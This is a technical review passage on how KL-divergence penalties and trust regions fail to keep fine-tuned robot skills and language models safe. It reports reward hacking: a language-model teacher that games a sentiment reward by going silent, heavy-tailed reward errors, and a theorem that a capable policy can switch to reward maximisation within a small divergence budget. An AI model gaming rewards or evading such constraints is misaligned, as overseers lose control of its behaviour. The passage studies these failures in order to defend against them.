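A limit that applied in every state would avoid the averaging, but a training algorithm can check it only in the states it has sampled. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the largest total variation over the entire state space, then estimates it from the states in the current batch. In the workshop, a batch of 2,000 steps has an 82% chance of containing no state with a person in reach.

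Methods for state-by-state safety make similar compromises. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to keep costs within their limit in each state with high probability. The KL coefficients in its theory often make steps very small, so the practical algorithm uses an average KL trust region around recent policies. Approximation errors can still violate the original constraints, so the algorithm searches backwards from each proposed update for a smaller one that satisfies them.

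Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a penalty that compares a policy's actions in a state with its actions when the robot's observation of that state is slightly wrong. The penalty uses the most damaging error within a set size for each visited state, then averages these worst cases over the visited states. Software can calculate guaranteed limits on the network's output for all such errors without trying them one by one. Andam and colleagues also treat robustness as a constraint. They require a minimum return under the worst errors and raise the penalty's weight whenever the policy falls short.

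For the workshop arm, this could prevent a small error in a person's measured position from causing a fast motion. But the penalty compares the tuned skill with itself, so it could be zero even if tuning made the arm fast at every nearby position.

Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the limit into the policy itself. The network proposes a Gaussian, and a final layer moves it back if it is too far from the old policy's Gaussian in that state. Let D be the squared distance between the proposed mean μ and the old mean μ_old, measured in the old policy's standard deviations, and let b be the limit on D. When D exceeds b, the layer outputs

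( μ + ω·μ_old ) / ( 1 + ω ),  where ω = √(D/b) − 1

If the limit is 0.03 and the network's mean is at a squared distance of 0.12 from the old one, ω is 1 and the layer outputs the midpoint between the two. That halves the distance, so the squared distance falls to 0.03. A similar step limits the change in the covariance.

The layer takes the old policy's output as an input, and the old policy has its own layer that takes the output of the policy before it. Computing this exactly would require storing and running every earlier network, and their number grows with each update. Otto and colleagues instead add a penalty that trains the network to reproduce the layer's output without the layer. They can apply this penalty only in states sampled during training, so the per-state limit is approximate in those states and unchecked elsewhere.

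Across 40 training runs per task, the layers kept the average change per update almost constant, while under a basic version of PPO it varied widely. Final returns were similar to PPO's or better. *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives* (2022) uses the same layers for policies that choose the parameters of a whole motion at once. In both cases the layers limit only the distance from the previous policy, so a skill can still drift by up to that limit at every update.

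Measuring from the frozen reference skill would remove both problems. The reference has no earlier layers behind it, so the robot would need to run only one extra network and could keep the layer after training. The limit would then hold in every state the arm encounters, including states absent from the training data. Otto and colleagues note that the limit can vary by state, so a designer could tighten it whenever the arm's sensors detect a person. With the standard deviation fixed and a limit of 0.01 nats near people, the chance of moving too fast there would be at most two in a million per step, twice that of the reference skill.

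## How a rare violation fits inside a small average penalty

Most anchoring methods penalise or cap the average KL divergence across states, and few limit it in each state separately. This allows rare violations in two ways. Within one state, an unlikely action can become thousands of times more likely while adding little to the KL divergence. Across states, a large change in a rarely visited state adds almost nothing to the average.

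### Two outcomes in one state

Consider the workshop arm with a person in reach, and sort its possible motions into two groups, too fast and slow enough. The reference skill moves too fast with probability q, one in a million, and the tuned skill does so with probability p. If tuning leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, the two divergences are

Reverse KL = p · ln( p/q ) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

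Forward KL = q · ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) · ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

Any other way of reaching the same p has a higher divergence, so these formulas give the lowest price of a given violation rate.

Suppose the designer allows 0.1 nats in this state. For reverse KL, q is small enough to ignore in the second term, and (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is close to −p. That leaves

p · [ ln(p/q) − 1 ] ≈ 0.1

At p = 0.012, the logarithm is about 9.4, and 0.012 × (9.4 − 1) is about 0.1. The arm can therefore move too fast 1.2% of the time, which is 12,000 times as often as the reference.

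For forward KL, the first term is only −0.00001 nats because it is multiplied by q. The rest is approximately −ln(1 − p), which must be about 0.1, so p ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

Forward KL allows more because the reference almost never made the fast motion, so the divergence registers little besides the slow motions that the skill has given up. A more careful reference helps a little under reverse KL and hardly at all under forward KL:

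| Reference skill's chance of moving too fast | Highest chance at 0.1 nats of reverse KL | Highest chance at 0.1 nats of forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 9.5% |
| Zero | Zero | 9.5% |

These chances are per step. If someone stays within reach for 100 steps and the steps are independent, a 1.2% chance per step means a 70% chance of at least one violation during the visit, compared with 0.01% for the reference. KL divergences add up over a run, so 0.1 nats per step is 10 nats per visit. If the whole visit were limited to 0.1 nats, the chance of a violation would be at most 2.3%.

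Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, advise counting total divergence for this reason. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They designed the policy so that its total reverse KL from the original model stayed within 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so even the 20-nat limit averaged only about 0.08 nats per token of transcript.

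The teacher used much of its 20-nat KL budget early on to switch to saying nothing. An empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added little to the KL. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's to the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time. A robot skill could show the same pattern if its inputs include the arm's current speed and the reference policy tends to maintain that speed, because only the first fast step would then add much to the KL.

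### Averaging over states

Now suppose tuning makes the arm move too fast every time a person is in reach. With p = 1, the reverse KL in those states is ln(1/q), or 13.8 nats. Only 1 in 10,000 states has a person in reach, so the average rises by 0.0014 nats. That is 1.4% of a 0.1-nat budget, so 98.6% remains for changes elsewhere. Forward KL would be infinite if the violation were certain, because the skill would never move slowly when a person is in reach. But if the arm moved too fast 99% of the time, forward KL would be only 4.6 nats in those states and 0.0005 nats on average.

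With an average divergence limit of 0.1 nats, a skill could violate the constraint every time in any group of states that makes up less than 0.72% of the total. To keep the divergence near people to 0.1 nats through the average limit alone, the designer would have to set that limit at 0.00001 nats. A Gaussian skill could then shift its mean action by only 0.0045 standard deviations in ordinary states, which is close to freezing the skill.

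Measurements on a language model show that a small average can hide large changes in behaviour. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is always finite. Over 98% of token positions had almost no divergence after one training method, as did over 83% after a less restrictive method without a KL penalty.

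The few changed positions accounted for the improvement. With the more restrictive method, training had raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 8% to about 25%. Meng and colleagues then let the original model choose the next token wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5% of them, brought accuracy back to the original level. The experiment concerns mathematical ability, and the changes occurred where they earned reward, but it shows that an average over decisions can be a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed.

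### Gaussian actions

A skill with continuous actions usually cannot make one bad motion more likely without changing the probabilities of other motions, because moving the mean shifts every action. For example, a skill less cautious than the workshop arm might have a Gaussian distribution of speeds near people, with the speed limit four standard deviations above the mean. It would exceed the limit about once in 32,000 steps. Shifting the mean up by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of ½ × 1², or 0.5 nats. The limit is then only three standard deviations above the mean, so the skill exceeds it about once in 741 steps, or 43 times as often.

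The increase is large because the ratio of tuned to reference probability grows exponentially with speed, from about 1.6 at the new mean to 33 at the limit. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over all the tuned skill's actions, most of which are near the mean.

| Shift in mean (standard deviations) | KL near people (nats) | Addition to the average over all states (nats) | Chance of exceeding the limit |
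|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0002 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0008 | 50% |

The Gaussian shape gives some protection, since a policy that could reshape its distribution freely could exceed the limit 7.4% of the time with the same 0.5 nats. Much of this protection disappears if training also adjusts the standard deviation. Widening the distribution by 77% without moving its mean also uses 0.5 nats, and it raises the chance of exceeding the limit to 1.2%, about 380 times the original figure.

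### When training makes the violation likely

A budget sets what is possible, and the reward largely determines what training does with it. Suppose moving too fast near a person earns g more units of reward than moving slowly. With reverse KL and temperature α, the best policy is the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward, so the odds of a violation are

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · exp( g/α )

Forward KL leads to a different formula. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on language models that settle on a single problem-solving strategy, derives it for a choice among several strategies. Each option's probability is β·π₀/(λ − R), where β is the penalty weight, π₀ the option's reference probability, R its reward and λ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the workshop arm, once g is well above β, the chance of moving slowly is about β/g, which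 no longer depends on the reference's one-in-a-million figure.

| Extra reward for moving too fast, divided by the penalty weight | Chance of moving too fast, reverse KL | Chance of moving too fast, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 2 | 7 in a million | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 13.8 | 50% | 93% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95% |

Reverse KL keeps violations rare over a much wider range of rewards, but beyond that range they quickly become common. When the extra reward doubles from 10 to 20 times the penalty weight, the violation goes from occasional to almost certain. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem with a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all, so they switched to a fixed budget.

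Averaging the reward and the penalty over the same states dilutes both equally, so at a fixed penalty weight it does not make the violation more attractive.

A rare violation can fit inside a small average penalty when training adjusts the penalty weight α to meet an average target, as SPiRL and Skill-Critic do. Suppose the target is 0.1 nats and the useful changes in ordinary states need only 0.05. Training keeps lowering α because the average is below target. As α approaches zero, even a tiny extra reward for moving fast near a person makes the violation almost certain. The average then rises to 0.0514 nats, still well under the target. If the useful changes in ordinary states needed far more than 0.1 nats, α would stay high and the penalty would protect people better. The arm's safety near people would therefore depend partly on how much reward it could gain by changing its behaviour when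 nobody is nearby.

### Violations without a reward

Tuning can also change a skill's behaviour near people even when the change earns no reward, because one network produces the actions in every state. Tang and Berseth (2024) study these side effects, known as churn, in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. For small updates, how much training on one state changes the output in another depends on how far the two outputs rely on the same weights. They point out that PPO can stay within its clipping range in the current batch and still exceed it in other states, including ones it trained on earlier.

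*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical Atari run of DQN, a single gradient update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. That figure probably overstates the risk for robot skills. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch its choice when two actions have nearly equal values, whereas a Gaussian skill's mean moves gradually.

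The average penalty limits some side effects. If shared weights make the arm faster by the same amount everywhere, the penalty also applies in ordinary states. A budget of 0.1 nats then limits the shift to 0.45 standard deviations, which raises the workshop arm's chance of moving too fast near a person from one in a million to about eight in a million. The budget protects much less when the change is concentrated near people, for example when tuning disables a unit that slows the arm around them. The KL penalty applies when the arm visits such a state, but these states supply only one ten-thousandth of the training signal.

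Tang and Berseth reduce churn by penalising changes in the policy on a second, randomly drawn batch of states, which improved PPO's returns on most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They measure those changes against a recent version of the policy, as in a trust region, rather than against the pretrained one.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

So far the extra reward has been a fixed number. If errors occasionally make the reward enormous, a policy can gain a great deal from an action it takes very rarely, with almost no increase in KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an output and X is the error.

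Their result depends on whether the reward under the original policy has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Given a heavy tail and a finite mean, some other distribution of rewards has a mean as high as one likes and a reverse KL as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it in three steps:

- Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t, leaving the shape of the distribution on each side unchanged.
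- The mean then rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t has moved to rewards above t.
- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F), where F is the original chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of exceeding it rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average reward rises by about 15.

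To extend this from rewards to policies, Kwa and colleagues assume that each action has a predictable effect and the total reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both assumptions because each token is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. A robot among moving people does not meet the first, so the theorem does not directly cover the workshop arm.

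If the errors give the measured reward a heavy tail while true usefulness has a light one, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the original policy have arbitrarily high measured reward but are no more useful than it. With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small rise in average reward. If error and usefulness are also independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

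The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues consider the bad outcome likely when designers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to reach a target, though they support this with an informal model, not a proof. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails, although one set of scores on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score and found a sequence so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

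In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. They trained a language model on these rewards and judged the results with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from its reference, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The transformation also makes large scores larger relative to a fixed penalty weight, so a relatively weaker penalty may explain part of the collapse. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unchanged and trained a policy to exploit a reward model's response to meaningless strings of tokens. Heavier tails still appeared, and an independent score again rose and then fell. Replacing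 KL with a divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily kept both scores rising together.

Clipping a robot's reward at each step would remove the heavy tail, including one caused by a faulty speed sensor, but it would not ensure that the robot follows the workshop rule. A bounded reward, such as one extra unit for moving fast, still makes a violation likely if the penalty weight is low enough.

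### What the penalty does prevent

Reverse KL gives one guarantee that still holds after averaging over states, however rarely the skill visits some of them. If the reference gives an action zero probability (q = 0) and the tuned skill gives it any positive probability p, the term p·ln(p/q) is infinite, and it stays infinite even when that state has a weight of only 1 in 10,000 in the average. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an outcome that is impossible under the original policy therefore stays impossible under any policy with a finite divergence from it.

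Forward KL averages over the reference's actions, so an action the reference never takes adds nothing to it directly. The penalty comes only from the probability that the tuned skill takes away from other actions. Giving 10% to a forbidden motion adds 0.105 nats, whatever the motion is. Behaviour cloning and kickstarting both use forward KL, so neither penalises a forbidden action for being forbidden.

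For actions that are unlikely but not impossible under the reference, the reverse KL penalty grows with the logarithm of their rarity. Each thousandfold reduction in the reference's violation rate adds 6.9 nats to the penalty for a violation that is certain to occur, and raises the reward needed to make it worthwhile by 6.9α. This gives real protection against extremely improbable actions, such as the text sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, but less against a one-in-a-million motion.

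Training with the penalty also doesn't favour violations that earn no extra reward. If moving fast and moving slowly lead to the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If moving fast loses reward, violations become rarer. On many tasks, breaking many of the safety rules probably earns nothing extra. The danger is greatest for rules that forbid something useful, such as speed.

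Evidence from language models partly supports the view that tuning mostly favours actions that were already plausible. Meng and colleagues looked at positions where training had strongly changed the distribution. Under the less restrictive method, only about 5% of the tokens that the trained model ranked first had an original probability below 1%. Under the more restrictive one, almost none did. But this depends on the training method, and *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes one that ranks tokens with an original probability below 0.1% first more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Even the 5% figure describes tokens far more common than the workshop arm's one-in-a-million motion, so it is weak evidence about actions that rare.

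The zero-probability guarantee rarely helps Gaussian skills, because a Gaussian gives every possible action some probability. A designer could cut off the reference's distribution at the speed limit whenever a person is in reach, but an ordinary Gaussian skill would then have an infinite divergence from the start. The designer would therefore have to cut off the tuned skill's distribution in the same states, and that cut-off would enforce the rule even without the KL penalty.

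## What the reference skill already permits

So far the workshop arm has had an almost perfect reference skill, which moves too fast near a person only one time in a million. Many real policies are much worse, and an anchor preserves their faults along with their abilities. For example, SPiRL's frozen driving skills kept hitting the wall.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robot policies for violations such as excessive contact and disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. *SafeStage* (2026) found a violation in 70.84% of successful runs, and in 73.16% when the prompt included safety instructions for the scenario. Keeping such a policy close to its pretrained version would preserve most of these violations.

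### Actions the demonstrators never took

Many reference skills are trained to imitate recordings, usually by minimising the forward KL from the demonstrators to the skill. Reverse KL would require the demonstrators' action probabilities, which the learner does not have, as *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out.

A skill must also act in states the recordings barely cover. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses a cloned policy that mixes the recorded action frequencies with a fixed prior distribution. If a state appears N times in the recordings and there are |A| possible actions, the prior has weight |A|/(N + |A|). Suppose the prior is uniform and two of the arm's ten possible motions are too fast. Even if every recorded motion was slow, the skill moves too fast 0.2% of the time in a state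 recorded 990 times, 10% in one recorded ten times and 20% in one never recorded. A neural network generalises from similar states instead of using this formula, so it may do better or worse.

Adding Gaussian noise has a similar effect. Skill-Critic's action prior is a Gaussian centred on the decoder's action, with standard deviation σ. Suppose the decoder keeps the arm's speed 0.2 units below the limit. At log σ = −3, the setting that worked well in the maze, actions sampled from the prior exceed the limit about 3 times in 100,000. At log σ = −1, they exceed it 29% of the time, even if the recordings contain no violations.

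Fitting the whole reference distribution to demonstrations can also make later training slow and unstable. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this problem with commonly used reference policies. Non-parametric references, which do not compress the demonstrations into a fixed set of weights, solved it.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

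A designer might reason that if the imitator is close to the demonstrators and the tuned skill is close to the imitator, the tuned skill must be fairly close to the demonstrators. That would follow for ordinary distances, which obey the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen and colleagues give a short counterexample, for any ε up to 1:

- The demonstrator never takes a certain action.
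- The imitator and the tuned policy both take it with probability ε/2.

The forward KL from the demonstrator to the imitator is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. The KL from the tuned policy to the imitator is zero. But the KL from the tuned policy to the demonstrator is infinite, because the tuned policy sometimes takes actions the demonstrator never takes.

The fault in this example was already in the imitator, and tuning has changed nothing. Tuning for reward can amplify such a fault. By the earlier two-outcome calculation, a KL limit of 0.1 nats near people allows a violation rate of 0.1% to rise to 3.7%.

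### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues also proved a result about an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no computer can run exactly. The imitator assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the demonstrators' actions, with more weight on shorter programs, and updates the weights as it receives recordings.

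By the theorem, once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while its total KL from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward function and the target level of reward. It does not depend on how long the policy runs or how safely the demonstrators behaved.

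The proof works as follows:

- Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and add code that maximises reward once the event has happened. Let Δ be the length of the added code in bits.
- Each extra bit halves a program's initial weight, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
- Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier recording can favour one over the other.
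- When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to reward maximisation. The log ratio between the maximiser's probabilities and the imitator's is at most Δ bits, and so is the KL divergence. In nats, that is 0.69Δ.

More recordings help very little, because they only rule out events that have already occurred. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a step whose number has a short description counts as such an event. A policy can imitate the demonstrators until the event occurs and save its KL budget for afterwards.

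The theorem implies danger only if near-maximum reward is harmful and the agent is capable enough to find a policy that achieves it. Cohen and colleagues argue that both could hold for very capable agents. They describe the fixed part of Δ as small, but code that searches over policies would probably take hundreds of bits, so the theorem does not show that a budget of 20 nats is too loose. Its main lesson is that a policy can switch to very different behaviour with a one-time increase in KL divergence, then continue with almost no further increase.

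### Spending a KL budget on silence

Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows this kind of switch. Its language-model teacher used much of its KL budget early on to fall silent. Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, was the imitator and also played the student. The teacher's network set how much of the remaining KL budget to use on each token.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewarded replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it still used almost all of that budget to make empty replies more likely. A language model judge preferred the original model to the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time.

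Doubling the length of the conversation halved the average budget per token. Even so, empty replies stayed about as common with a total budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Always doing something that the imitator does with probability p adds ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always behave in a way that the imitator would in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep silent like this even that often in real conversations. They did not measure the human rate, but if they are right, the policy was further from the people in the training data than from the model imitating them.

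The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple pattern, but not because it maximised reward, so the result does not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple. Mixtral is also not a Solomonoff predictor or a robot skill. A skill that sees only the current state may be less able to settle into a pattern based on its own past actions.

### An imitator that asks for help

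Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

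Suppose that under one plausible model the demonstrator always moves slowly near a person, and under another they move fast 5% of the time. The cautious imitator moves slowly 95% of the time, asks for help the other 5%, and never chooses to move fast.

This avoids the failure of the triangle inequality. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. For any tuned policy π,

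KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

so a limit on the left-hand side also limits the right. An action the demonstrator never takes has zero probability under the cautious imitator, and a finite KL budget rules it out.

In a toy problem with about half a million possible demonstrators, the imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. It requested help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

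The theoretical limit on questions is much weaker. A threshold α decides which models count as plausible, and the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 0.001 and 99% confidence, α is 0.00001 and the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Questions must eventually become rare, but the formula allows an impractically large number before then.

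Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might help, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which is often unrealistic. A robot arm also may not have time to wait for an answer.

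Other work shows when asking for help can be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, how often the agent asks and its shortfall in safety can both approach zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that also pursue reward, by letting them transfer knowledge between similar states.

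*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related, computable method. It draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it high probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where the designer chooses s.

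Suppose a designer applied this method to three reference skills for the workshop. Two move too fast near a person one time in a million, and the third does so 10% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, the chance of a fast motion is at most five in a million, compared with 3.3% when picking a skill at random. The method abstains often if the safe skills rarely agree, and it offers little protection if all three skills learned the same fault from the same recordings.

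### Skill priors that have never seen a mistake

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that training a skill only on safe recordings can make the skill less safe. Unsafe actions are then missing from the training data, and generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the data they were trained on.

SAFER trains on labelled examples of both kinds. Its main training objective is

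log p(safe action) − λ · log p(unsafe action)

which makes safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The network also infers a "safety variable" from recent camera images, which can record things such as the position of an obstacle. On a new task, the skills stay frozen and the planner may choose only codes within a fixed range. Slack and colleagues set this range so that at most 15% of the actions within it were unsafe, according to the labelled data.

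The SAFER experiments use simulated grasping tasks based on the board game Operation, in which an arm must remove an object from a container without touching the sides. The table shows average violations over 50,000 training steps. PARROT is an earlier skill prior, trained here only on safe, successful recordings. Contextual PARROT adds the safety variable but is also trained without unsafe examples.

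| Task | Learning from scratch | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 5,929 | 610 |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 1,576 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 1,039 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 5,056 | 455 |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 2,796 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 2,085 | 7 |

PARROT had more violations than learning from scratch on three of the six tasks, though the differences on tasks 5 and 6 are small compared with the variation between runs. Contextual PARROT is the better comparison for SAFER because it differs only in lacking the unsafe examples, and it had more violations than SAFER on every task. SAFER also had the highest success rate on all six tasks, from 21% to 89%.

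Simply adding unsafe recordings to PARROT's training data made violations more frequent, because PARROT imitates all its training data. Training with SAFER's objective but without the safety variable never achieved more than 10% success on the two tasks tested.

SAFER still touched the container on 3.4% of steps in task 5. Its proof that some range of codes contains only safe actions assumes that the trained prior rates every safe action far above every unsafe one. The 15% limit is only an estimate from data for the frozen skills, so a designer who tuned them would have to measure it again. The method also needs recorded or simulated failures, which may be hard to obtain when the failure is an injury.

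*HazardArena* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training a real robot on examples of refusal. After fine-tuning on safe examples alone, the policy completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of hazardous ones. With refusal examples added, it completed 47.4% and 0.4%.

### Predicting which skills are risky

A designer can leave the skill prior unchanged and train a separate network to predict when a skill will cause a violation. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) does this with skills learned as in SPiRL. Its predictor estimates the probability that using skill z in state s will lead to a violation before the skill ends.

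Demonstrations contain few violations, and a run without a violation may still have come close to one. Zhang and Guo therefore treat state–skill pairs that led to violations as unsafe and all other pairs as unlabelled, not as safe. The training loss corrects for the estimated share of unsafe pairs among the unlabelled ones.

When choosing a skill, the planner samples several candidates, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, samples again around them, and repeats. The risk predictor continues to learn from new violations during training. The planner also has a KL penalty for diverging from the skill prior.

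Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots that must not fall or hit their heads. They scored each method by dividing its average reward per step by its total number of violations, so higher scores are better. Their method had the best average score on three robots. It scored 173.7 on Cheetah, against 147.0 for the next best method, but led by only 0.72 to 0.71 on Humanoid. In an ablation on two robots, removing the predictor but keeping the learned skills gave a much worse trade-off between reward and falls. With only a tenth of the demonstrations, the score fell from 23.5 to 10.1 on one of these robots and from 8.9 to 4.9 on the other.

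This score can improve when reward rises, even if the robot falls just as often. The planner also picks the least risky candidate it finds, which may still be dangerous if every available skill is unsafe in that state.

### Measuring the reference before anchoring to it

Before adding an anchor, designers should measure how often the reference skill breaks the rule in states where the rule applies. As the anchor gets stronger, the tuned skill's violation rate approaches the reference's. If the reference's rate is too high, a stronger anchor will not fix it, and designers should correct the reference first or choose another.

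The measurement should count only runs in which the skill attempts the task. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), fine-tuning on safety-annotated data raised the violation rate of one policy, SmolVLA, from 16.8% to 37.3% across all runs, but lowered it among runs in which the policy engaged with the task. Before fine-tuning, the policy had often seemed safe because it did nothing. *HazardArena* likewise warns that a robot may begin a hazardous task and fail to complete it because it dropped the object.

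If a skill has no violations in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/n. Confirming the workshop arm's rate of one in a million would take about 3 million trials with a person, or a realistic stand-in, within the arm's reach. Collecting that many in ordinary operation would take 30 billion steps, so the designer would have to create these situations deliberately, probably in simulation.

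## How the planner moves skills into states where the anchor is weak

How often a skill breaks a rule depends on what it does in each state and how often it reaches that state. An anchor on the skill limits changes in what the skill does. The planner decides when to call the skill, what input to give it and which skill runs before it, so tuning the planner changes how often each state comes up, an effect called planner-induced distribution shift.

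Let d(s) be the share of a skill's calls that begin in state s, and f(s) the chance that a call from s breaks the rule. The violation rate per call is R = Σ d(s)·f(s). With d₀, f₀ and R₀ for the values before tuning, the change is

R − R₀ = Σ d(s)·[ f(s) − f₀(s) ] + Σ [ d(s) − d₀(s) ]·f₀(s)

The first sum comes from changes to the skill, and the second from changes in where the planner uses it. An anchor on the skill directly limits only the first sum.

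The second sum can be large even if the skill never changes. Suppose "place" swings the arm too fast in 5% of the calls that begin with the elbow folded and a person in reach. Before tuning, 1 call in 10,000 began that way, so the fault caused 5 violations per million calls, and a test of 10,000 ordinary calls would have had a 95% chance of missing it. The planner then learns that folding the elbow first saves time, and 1 call in 5 begins that way. The skill now breaks the rule in 1 call in 100, which is 2,000 times as often. Neither the skill's outputs nor its weights have moved, so the KL penalty, the cloning loss and the EWC penalty are all zero, and freezing the skill would not have prevented the extra violations.

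### New entry states

An entry state is the state in which the planner hands control to a skill. In pretraining, a skill usually starts from tidy, typical states, but in a hierarchy the skill starts wherever the previous one stopped. *Discovering Temporal Structure* treats this dependence between parts of a hierarchy as a general problem, and robotics papers have measured some of its harmful effects.

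Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested the same skills in two ways in a household simulator. They first started each skill from a state recorded in a demonstration, and 90 of 104 attempts across seven skills succeeded. Then a planner called the skills one after another in the same scenes, and the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of each task's plan.

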